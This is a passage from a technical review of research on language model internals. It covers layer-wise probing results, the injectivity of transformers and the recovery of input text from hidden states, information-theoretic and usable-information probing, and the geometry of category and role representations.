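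Their SentEval probes were MLPs, so the pattern might have depended on nonlinear decoding. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) trained linear probes on the same five tasks in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, a study of why middle layers best predict human brain activity. They used three OPT and three Pythia models, with 100,000 training sentences per task. Accuracy on the syntactic and semantic tasks was again highest near the peak in intrinsic dimension, while accuracy on the surface tasks dropped over the layers.

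This supports claim 2 for these models and tasks, but "full abstraction" is a strong description of what the tasks measure. In all three higher-level tasks, the probe has to detect whether someone has altered a sentence. In "The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility", the word "chalk" is very improbable, and language models are trained mainly to estimate such probabilities. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that something unexpected occurred, even if the model's representation didn't capture what the sentence means or place it near its paraphrases.

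### Why the middle layers look different

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. A SentEval probe is trained on thousands of examples and can ignore most of the vector, while the triplet test uses the whole vector and includes a distractor chosen to make the test hard. Acevedo and colleagues also compared paraphrases by distance, but against unrelated sentences, which is much easier than the triplet test. In DeepSeek-V3, they found that the similarity of paraphrases was low in the early layers, then high from the middle layers until the last layer.

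Deng's results make it unlikely that the middle layers generally represent meaning poorly. Probes applied after the model had read both sentences together did best at layer 16 of 32 in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral.

The way researchers combine token vectors also affects the results. Both SentEval studies used the last token's vector, the only one computed from the whole passage. For MTEB, Rizwan and colleagues averaged over tokens in Llama and Gemma and used the last token in the embedding models. They ran their triplet test both ways on the same sentences, which allows a direct comparison. The averaged vectors often showed a dip in the middle, while the last-token vectors mostly stagnated or improved slowly.

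One possible reason is the special token that many models place at the start of every text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that its hidden state becomes enormous in the middle layers, often 1,000 or more times its earlier length. If an average includes this token, it can swamp the rest. Write the start token's state as s and the sum of the other states as r. For T tokens the average is

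(s + r) / T

Rescaling this vector to unit norm cancels T. When s is very large, two sentences then differ mainly in the sum r rather than in an average, and r tends to be larger for longer sentences. A distractor usually has the same length as its anchor, while a paraphrase often doesn't, so the paraphrase would be at a disadvantage in the layers where s is very large.

Neither group tested this explanation, and it can't explain every dip. The probes for token identity and word sense dip too, even though they read one token at a time. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip in the KaLM model, whose token vectors are not especially compressed in the middle layers.

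The start token helps explain how researchers can call the same layers both compressed and high-dimensional. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured compression across the tokens of a single text, where the start token's huge vector accounts for nearly all the variation. Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension across the last tokens of thousands of different texts, which excludes the start token.

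Finally, the models differ. Three of the six models that Rizwan and colleagues tested are versions of Gemma 3, and they ran the word-sense test only on Gemma. Acevedo and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B departs from the usual pattern, since the similarity of its paraphrases rises earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 and then dips. The dip may therefore be stronger in Gemma than in most models, though Rizwan and colleagues report it for Llama too. Which layers count as "the middle" also varies. In the study by Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 4 of 12 in the smallest Pythia and at layer 9 of 12 in the smallest OPT.

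Even after these adjustments, two studies disagree about which layers score best. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 32 MTEB tasks on a range of models and found the best scores between 25% and 75% of the way through the layers, 10% to 20% better than in early or late layers. A range that wide could hide a dip at the halfway point, but Rizwan and colleagues usually found the best scores in the last few layers. The two groups used different models and different selections of tasks, so it's unclear which difference is responsible. Running the same tasks on the same models, with and without the start token in the average, would at least isolate the effect of pooling.

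## Recovering the whole input from a hidden state

In the middle layers of several models, a linear probe has trouble identifying the token at a given position. The model may have discarded the exact words by then, or kept them in a form the probe can't read. A 2025 theorem supports the second explanation, at least for idealised transformers, and algorithms based on it have reconstructed short texts word for word from hidden states.

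### Different inputs give different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token of the last layer. A function is injective if no two inputs share an output. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights that the model starts from. The theorem has these assumptions:

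- The model is a decoder-only transformer, which reads text from left to right, as most current chatbots do. It has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.
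- All arithmetic uses exact real numbers.

A model with a single weight θ shows the idea of the proof. Suppose it maps one prompt to θ² and another to 2θ. The outputs coincide only if θ is 0 or 2, and someone who draws θ from a bell curve has zero probability of hitting either value exactly. For a real transformer the argument goes as follows:

1. Take two prompts. The squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane.
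2. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts. If the last tokens differ, one can switch off the layers, so that the last hidden state is just the token's embedding plus its position. If the prompts differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position.
3. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making these prompts collide. Since the number of possible pairs is finite, the probability is also zero for all pairs together.
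4. A gradient descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore leaves the probability of a collision at zero.

The theorem also applies before training, so injectivity does not show that a model has learned anything. Real training also breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer, but notes that it does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision arithmetic, both common in practice. Whether real models have collisions is therefore partly an empirical question.

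### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through six kinds of model, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs of prompts. They found no collisions, which they defined as a distance below 0.000001. In Llama, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. Hidden states also get longer with depth, and von Strauss found that the gaps stay roughly constant relative to that length, so the larger distances don't mean that prompts become easier to tell apart.

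Prompts from a random sample are rarely near-duplicates, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a harder test. They took the ten prompts with the smallest distances and appended each token in the vocabulary separately to each prompt. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this gives about 343 billion pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, and again no pair collided.

Coarse rounding can give different prompts the same hidden state. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per number, all the sampled prompts still had distinct hidden states. At 4 bits, which leaves about 16 possible values per number, 1,713 pairs of hidden states became identical, mostly in the deeper layers.

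Repetitive text can make different inputs hard to tell apart from their hidden states, even at ordinary precision. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence after its last token is repeated once more. They proved that, if the influence of position fades with distance, the final states of the two get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. In Gemma 7B, the gap between the states for a run of ones and for the same run with an extra one was near the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. The two states still differ in exact arithmetic, but if the computer rounds them to the same numbers, the model has to continue both prompts in the same way, so it can't count the ones correctly in both.

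Some very long prompts must share a hidden state. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. Specifying a token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so above roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so this doesn't show that any two ordinary texts share a hidden state.

### Rebuilding the text token by token

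Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT. Its user needs the model's weights and the hidden states of every token position at one layer. It relies on the fact that, in a decoder-only model, the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position:

1. For the first position, run candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed hidden state, and keep that token.
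2. For the second position, put the recovered token first, try candidates after it, and again keep the one that matches.
3. Continue to the end of the text.

Because the map from prompts to hidden states is almost surely injective, exactly one token matches at each position. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT uses gradients to try the most likely candidates first.

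SIPIT recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts from GPT-2's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. About a tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the algorithm can't have depended on guessing plausible English. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 270 of the 128,000 possible tokens at each position.

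In a further test with prompts of up to 200 tokens, SIPIT's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. At each position, SIPIT has to identify the current token. Rizwan and colleagues gave their failed probe the same task, though mostly on other models. The probe had only the hidden state, while SIPIT also has the preceding tokens and the model itself, so it can guess a token and check it.

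Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a method with less guessing. At each position they feed the model an arbitrary vector in place of a token's embedding, and adjust it by gradient descent until the model produces the observed hidden state. Only then do they look up the nearest real tokens and test them in order. They used the last layer of GPT-2 small and ten-token extracts from web pages:

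| Setting | Maximum search steps per token | Candidate tokens | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

A prompt counts as a failure if even one token is wrong. Since a longer search recovered far more prompts from the same kind of hidden state, most failures at the settings with shorter searches must have come from the search and not from missing information. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts that both methods attempted, at 0.65 seconds per token, while the high-accuracy setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

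The tokens that failed most often were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such common tokens lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits lie further apart. The paper counts failures, though, and these tokens are also the most common in English, so their frequency probably explains part of the pattern.

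### A decoder that gets only one vector

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that language model embeddings usually contain relatively little information about the input. Badger froze a model, took the last token's hidden state at the last layer, and trained a second network, the decoder, to write out the whole text from that one vector. These are the percentages of tokens that the decoder got right on varied web text:

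| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

The decoder recovered almost nothing at 512 tokens. In a separate experiment with small transformers, it got 5.0% of tokens right from a trained model and 4.7% from an untrained one. An untrained network with a different architecture also gave 4.7%, which suggests that 4.7% is the score for always guessing the most common token.

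The cause is not a lack of room in the vector. Badger also trained autoencoders, networks trained to compress a text into one vector and reproduce it. A transformer autoencoder reproduced 95% of tokens for 256-token texts and 43% for 512-token texts. When Badger froze a 512-token autoencoder and trained a new decoder on its vectors, as in the main experiment, the new decoder reproduced 33.5% of tokens. The method can therefore extract a good deal of detail from a vector that stores it accessibly. But it scored about ten points below the autoencoder whose encoder and decoder were trained together, so its results may understate what a vector holds.

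Badger doesn't dispute injectivity, and considers it almost guaranteed that different texts in any finite dataset get different vectors. The paper asks instead whether someone can find a working inverse with limited computing power, which it sets at about 96 hours on a V100, an older graphics processor. The procedures differ in what they have to work with:

| | SIPIT | Słowikowski and Majewski | Badger |
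|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Every position, any one layer | Every position, last layer | Last position, last layer |
| Runs the model to check guesses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order of recovery | One token at a time, given the earlier ones | One token at a time, given the earlier ones | All tokens together |
| Prompt length in the accuracy tests | 10–20 tokens | 10 tokens | 16–512 tokens |

The last vector may be unique to its text and still be very hard to decode. Someone who has only that vector and the model's weights can check a guess at the whole text by running the model on that guess. But they can't confirm the first token before guessing the others, so a plain search for a 20-token prompt would have to go through all 10⁹⁴ possibilities. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, and leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

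Like Badger's decoder, a linear probe gets one vector and can't run the model to check its answer. It is also far less powerful than a decoder with many layers, so its failure to recover a detail is even weaker evidence that the detail has disappeared.

### Information that a model cannot add

An earlier paper, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), makes a related point about categories. It treats probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information. Let T be a label, such as a word's part of speech, S the sentence, and R the hidden states the model computes from S. The mutual information I(T; S) is the number of bits by which knowing S reduces the uncertainty about T.

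- I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), because R is computed from S, and processing can't add information.
- I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), because an injective model allows S to be computed back from R.
- Therefore I(T; R) = I(T; S).

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT is injective, reasoning that two sentences are extremely unlikely to get exactly the same real-valued vector. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that decoder-only models are injective even when only the last token's vector is considered.

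By this measure, every layer of an injective model, even one with random weights, holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A probe therefore can't show that the model has added information. A perfect probe would measure how well English sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about English rather than the model. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the distinction behind control tasks, between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task, because there is no difference in terms of mutual information. They therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex.

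Their own results show the limits of this view. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, one can work out the word from BERT's vector and then look up its fastText vector, so BERT's vectors must hold at least as much information about part of speech. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish, for example, even though they trained 50 MLP probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute this impossible result to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. They evidently measured how much information a probe could extract from the vectors, rather than how much the vectors contained.

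### Usable information

The usual reply to the mutual information argument is that what matters is how easily a probe can extract a property. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reason for probing, but wrote that the field still needed a rigorous definition of ease. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. They choose a class V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes, and define

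H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(y given x) that any predictor f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

The second quantity is usable information, the number of bits by which X reduces the best permitted predictor's loss on Y. If V, the set of permitted predictors, contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original, but someone who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, and a language model layer can likewise make a property usable by a linear probe.

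It can also do the reverse. Let x be 1 for the word "robin" and −1 for "trout", and let y be 1 if the word is the subject of its sentence and −1 if it is the object. All four combinations are equally common. Suppose the hidden state is (x, y) in an early layer, (xy, y) in a middle layer and (x, y) again in a late layer:

| Input | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, subject | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
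| robin, object | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| trout, subject | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| trout, object | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Information about the word that a linear probe can use | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Without the hidden state, the best prediction gives each word a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. In the early layer, a linear probe can identify the word from the first coordinate and bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, a reduction of 1 bit in the limit.

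In the middle layer, the two robins sit at opposite corners of a square and the two trouts at the other corners, so no straight line separates the robins from the trouts. If a linear probe assigns more probability to the correct label on some inputs, it assigns less on others. Its lowest average loss is therefore still 1 bit, and the usable information is zero.

The middle layer still contains the full bit, though. Multiplying its two coordinates gives xy × y, which is x, so a probe that can multiply coordinates recovers it. The mutual information is 1 bit in all three layers. When a later layer does this multiplication, the word becomes linearly decodable again. Token and lemma probes in several real models show a similar dip and partial recovery, although nobody has shown that those models do anything like this multiplication. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable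 Information* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way can have high total but low usable information about it.

The definition leaves the choice of V open. If V is very wide, every injective representation again looks equally informative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes a related problem with methods that match a network's hidden states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. With nonlinear maps, the match reached over 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights. A good reason to use linear probes for questions about how a model arranges its information is that attention and feed-forward parts both begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state's numbers. The information a linear probe can read is therefore also what the next layer can pick up most directly.

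Usable information also assumes the best probe in the class, while a real probe has to learn from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, therefore revised the earlier approach with a measure that, like description length, depends on the amount of training data. With very few examples, the probes overfitted, so their predictions were worse with BERT's vectors than without them.

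A low score from a linear token probe in a middle layer therefore means that the token is hard to read with that kind of probe and that much data. The hidden state may still contain the token. To show that information was lost, a researcher would have to find different inputs whose hidden states are identical at the precision the model runs at. Long runs of a repeated digit come close to producing such states.

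## Animal, bird, robin: do categories and finer distinctions have different directions?

Claim 3 is that when a hidden state keeps both the exact word and its category, it keeps them in different directions. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) make this precise by predicting that the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the vector from "animal" to "bird". They found such right angles at the output end of two models, but critics then found them for nonsense categories too.

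### Category vectors at the output

A token's score is the inner product of the final hidden state with the token's row in the model's output matrix, called its unembedding vector. If someone adds a vector v to the final hidden state, the log-odds of word y against word y′ change by

v · (g(y) − g(y′))

where g(y) is the unembedding vector of y. The change is the same in every context.

Park and colleagues require that adding the animal vector makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between kinds of animal. A vector that also favoured birds over fish would be a mixture of "animal" and "bird". By the formula above, every animal word must then have the same inner product with the animal vector. All other words must share a different value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues also set the vector's length so that its inner product with each animal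 word equals its squared length.

Here is a small vocabulary that meets these conditions, with (1, 0, 0) as the animal vector and (1, 1, 0) as the bird vector:

| Word | Unembedding vector | Inner product with animal | Inner product with bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| owl | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| trout | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| salmon | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| hammer | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

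The animal and bird vectors are 45 degrees apart, because a bird is also an animal. But the step from animal to bird is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. Adding the animal vector raises the scores of all four animals by 1, so their odds against "hammer" grow by a factor of 2.7, while the odds of robin against trout stay the same. Adding the step raises the birds' scores by 1 and lowers the fish scores by 1, so the odds of robin against trout grow by a factor of 7.4. The third axis, which separates robin from owl, is perpendicular to both the animal vector and the step.

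Park and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever such vectors exist. The difference between the vectors for two kinds of animal, such as bird and mammal, is also perpendicular to the animal vector, and each step down the hierarchy is perpendicular to the step before it.

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles. The model's probabilities don't change if one multiplies all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix and transforms the hidden states to compensate, but the angles do. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x − y, y) turns (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, into a perpendicular pair. Park and colleagues therefore need a reason to prefer one way of measuring. They use what they call a causal inner product, which makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely of each other, such as a person's sex and the language of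 the text. They estimate it with

g(y) = C^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

where γ(y) is the raw unembedding vector and C is the covariance of these vectors over the vocabulary. This operation is called whitening. Afterwards, the vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Each category had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, which contains about 256,000 tokens, each with an unembedding vector of 2,048 numbers. They estimated each category's vector with linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words lie close together and far from the rest. The results for Llama-3-8B were largely the same.

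The researchers first tested whether the category vectors generalized to words not used to estimate them. They estimated each vector from 70% of the category's words and projected the remaining 30% onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for everything else. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled which vector belonged to which word, the held-out average also fell to about 0.

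Across the noun hierarchy, a category's vector was also nearly at right angles to the step to its subcategory, with a cosine close to 0. The next table shows how much adding a contrast between two categories, scaled to length 1, changes the log-odds. The ± figures are standard deviations over pairs of words.

| Contrast added | Change in the same contrast | Change in a contrast one level down |
|---|---|---|
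| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the prediction well, but individual words do not. Whitening sets the vocabulary's standard deviation to 1 along every direction, so two random words would differ by about 1.4 along the plant-to-animal direction. Mammal-reptile pairs differ by 1.22, only slightly less. Adding the animal contrast therefore keeps mammals and reptiles balanced on average, but it shifts the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile almost as much as between two random words. These figures also come from arithmetic on the unembedding vectors, not from text the model wrote, and the words in the table were among those used to fit the category vectors.

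The right-angle test also requires at least 50 words per category, so even its narrowest categories are much broader than "robin". It compares broad categories with narrower ones, and provides little evidence about how categories relate to exact words.

### Right angles for nonsense categories

The critics' case is that whitening in a high-dimensional space produces these right angles for almost any set of categories. They made it briefly in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and at more length in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran Park and colleagues' code with three changes:

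- They replaced the animals with emotions. Words for joy scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected opposites to get negative values.
- They made up five categories of random words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These showed the same right angles as the animals.
- They replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one, and the right angles were still there.

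The emotions are the weakest of these controls. Under Park and colleagues' definition, a word outside a category should score zero on that category's vector, so "bliss" should score zero on the sadness vector, just as "hammer" should. The controls that use nonsense words and a random matrix are harder to rebut.

*Intricacies* explains them using a model with six tokens, a to f, and at least six dimensions, so whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and a alone a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and lant is (1, 0, 0) in the coordinates for a, b and c. The step from blegg to lant is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Its inner product with blegg is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0, so the prediction holds exactly even though the category is meaningless.

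Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all their vectors perpendicular. But two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√2048, or about 0.02, which is close enough to zero for the argument to hold approximately.

A little geometry shows how easily these right angles arise. Suppose that half of the animals are birds and half are fish, and that each category's vector is the average of its words. The animal vector is then (bird + fish)/2 and the step to bird is (bird − fish)/2. Their inner product is

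(length of bird² − length of fish²) / 4

It is zero whenever the two subcategory vectors have the same length, whatever the angle between them. Park and colleagues use category vectors that are not exactly averages, but they note that these vectors are similar to averages.

Park and colleagues ran controls for right angles that arise by chance. In one, they replaced the true parent category with a random one, and the cosine moved far from 0. Lee and colleagues point out that this was bound to happen. If the vectors for mammal and a random category r are perpendicular, the inner product of (mammal − r) with r is minus the squared length of r. For vectors of equal length, that gives a cosine of −0.71, so the control would give this result even if nothing in the model reflected a hierarchy.

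In another control, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, and the right angles remained. They attribute this to set inclusion, meaning that every word in the subcategory is also in the parent category, as with the bleggs. To break the inclusion, they estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words. The real vectors still gave right angles, but the shuffled ones gave a cosine of about −0.2. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the right angles reflect meaning.

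That inference is weaker than it looks, because the −0.2 comes from sampling noise. The average of a few shuffled vectors is mostly noise, and when parent and child use different samples, some of the parent's noise is missing from the child. If all the word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the expected cosine is −0.24 for a subcategory with half of the parent's words and −0.16 for one with a quarter. Real animal words share a component, so their average contains proportionally less noise and the bias is smaller. The control therefore mostly confirms the earlier finding from held-out words that members of a real category share a direction.

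The objection doesn't undermine that finding, since a nonsense category gives no way to recognise its other members. The right angles are much weaker evidence for claim 3. They also disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them, so the result depends on how they measured angles.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that the hierarchy in these vectors is real but arises simply because words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text.

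They measured co-occurrence relative to what the words' frequencies would predict, and found that it falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy. The curve they fitted is

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 d)

Word2vec, an early method for making word vectors, produces vectors whose inner products approximately match such co-occurrence values. Take bird and fish, which are both animals, and flower and tree, which are both plants. Bird and fish are two steps apart, which gives an inner product of 0.17. Bird and flower are four steps apart, which gives 0.01. Each word's inner product with itself is f(0), or 1.97. The main directions of variation in these four vectors are then:

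| Direction | Variation along it |
|---|---|
| All four words together | 1.967 + 0.166 + 2 × 0.014 = 2.16 |
| Animals against plants | 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.11 |
| Bird against fish | 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 |

These directions are perpendicular, and the broad distinction comes before the finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds in any symmetrical binary tree, as long as co-occurrence stays positive and falls with distance. They then sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each top word, and compared the predicted directions with those in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. Both sets of vectors matched the theory substantially better than they did when shuffled among the words.

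The conclusions for Gemma were similar with and without whitening. That the broad distinctions come first is better evidence of a hierarchy than the right angles, since neither whitening nor high dimension would produce that order. Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' cosine test on vectors built purely from the fitted curve, and the cosines were again near 0, though not exactly 0. Nobody designed those vectors to allow changing "bird" without changing "animal", so near-right angles in Gemma are not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for doing so.

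The test leaves out ambiguous words and uses unembedding vectors, which are the same in every context, so it can't show how a model arranges the meanings of "saw" in a particular sentence.

### Sums of fillers and roles

In a sentence, a word also has a role, such as subject or object. A model that represented "the robin sees the trout" by just adding a vector for robin to a vector for trout couldn't tell it from "the trout sees the robin". In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose that hidden states are sums of tensor products, an idea that Paul Smolensky introduced in the 1980s. Each product combines a filler (here, the word) with a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector.

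Let robin be (1, 0) and trout (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (1, 1). Robin as subject gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and trout as object gives (0, 0, 1, 1). The two sentences then have different hidden states:

| Sentence | Subject part | Object part | Hidden state h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robin sees the trout | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| The trout sees the robin | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |

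The two role vectors are the ones that "cat" and "happy" had in the earlier example, so (1, −1) again reads the first without interference from the second. Applying (1, −1) to each half of h recovers the subject's filler, which gives a linear probe:

- score for robin = h₁ − h₂
- score for trout = h₃ − h₄

The scores are 1 and 0 for the first sentence and 0 and 1 for the second. The probe is always right, and we can derive it from the structure without any training. For the object, the vector (0, 1) works the same way, so the scores are h₂ and h₄.

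In such a representation, the difference between robin and trout has no single direction. Replacing robin with trout changes h by (−1, 0, 1, 0) in the subject role and by (−1, −1, 1, 1) in the object role. The cosine between the two changes is 0.71, the same as between the two role vectors. If the role vectors were perpendicular, the cosine would be 0, and a probe trained to tell robins from trouts as subjects would be useless for objects. The word and its role are both fully recoverable, but the model separates them as factors in a product rather than as two directions. Claim 3 leaves out this possibility.

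### Built and trained probes

For a real network, Zhang and McCoy have to find the vectors first. They fit an encoder of the form

h ≈ W × (sum of filler-role products) + b

to the network's hidden states. They then approximately invert W, apply the vector for the chosen role and compare the result with each filler's vector. All these steps are linear, so together they make one linear probe. No one trains this probe as a classifier, but fitting the encoder requires thousands of hidden states and a record of which word fills which role in each. The method therefore uses the same labels as an ordinary probe.

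Their small models are recurrent networks of three types: a plain RNN, a GRU and an LSTM. Each learned to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. One probe per position had to name the token there, with guessing at 5%. These are the lowest and highest accuracies over the six positions and both tasks, in percent:

| Network | Trained probes | Built probes |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.8–100 | 93.2–100 |
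| GRU | 58.7–100 | 57.3–100 |
| LSTM | 65.9–100 | 63.5–100 |

The built probes mostly did well and badly at the same positions as the trained ones, though neither type was always more accurate. For one position in the LSTM, the built probe scored 71.7% and the trained one 85.1%, while for another the built probe scored 75.6% and the trained one 65.9%. When Zhang and McCoy replaced the hidden state with the encoder's approximation, the networks still wrote out at least 99.9% of sequences correctly, so the low probe scores do not mean that the networks had lost the tokens.

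They also used 29,645 sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. In ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the built probe identified the subject with 89.6% accuracy and the trained one with 99.3%. In EmbeddingGemma and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the built probes came within 1.6 points of the trained ones or beat them. At the last layer of three large language models, the two kinds of probe again performed about equally well. But the encoder accounted for only 64% to 74% of the variation in those models' hidden states, compared with 90% to 94% for the sentence-embedding models.

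Zhang and McCoy suggest that probes for different roles draw on the same filler vectors. Most of their results don't test this, because with 82 words and at least 128 numbers per filler, the encoder has room to give "actor as subject" and "actor as object" unrelated vectors. A good fit therefore shows that the hidden state is roughly the sum of a subject part, a verb part and an object part, but these parts could still come from a list with a separate entry for each word in each role. Better evidence comes from an exploratory experiment that left some word-role pairs out of the encoder's training. The encoder still worked for those pairs, which it couldn't do if each pair's vector were unrelated to the others.

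### When training makes directions parallel

A filler's direction may change with its role, and a category's direction may likewise change with the context. Yang and colleagues, whose score α measures how parallel a concept's directions are in two contexts, also worked out when training makes them parallel. In their setting of shapes and colours, the step from circle to square is S + I for red items and S − I for blue ones. S is the part that depends on shape alone, and I is the part that depends on the combination of shape and colour. If S and I are perpendicular, and ν is the squared length of I divided by that of S, then

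α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

The same formula gives a score for the network's inputs and for the targets it learns to predict. For a two-layer linear network, Yang and colleagues proved that training ends at

α = (1 − √(νₓ νᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓ νᵧ))

where νₓ belongs to the inputs and νᵧ to the targets. Suppose that the shape directions in the inputs are perpendicular for red and blue, so νₓ is 1, and that νᵧ is 1/4, which gives the targets a score of 0.6. The trained network then ends at 1/3. If νᵧ is 0, it ends at 1, however tangled the inputs are.

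A language model is trained to predict the next word. Making "robin" or "hammer" plural changes the likely next words in similar ways, since both plurals go with "are" and not "is". Under the theory, we would therefore expect the directions for number to be fairly parallel across nouns, and less parallel for a property whose effect on the next word depends on the noun. Yang and colleagues did not test this example.

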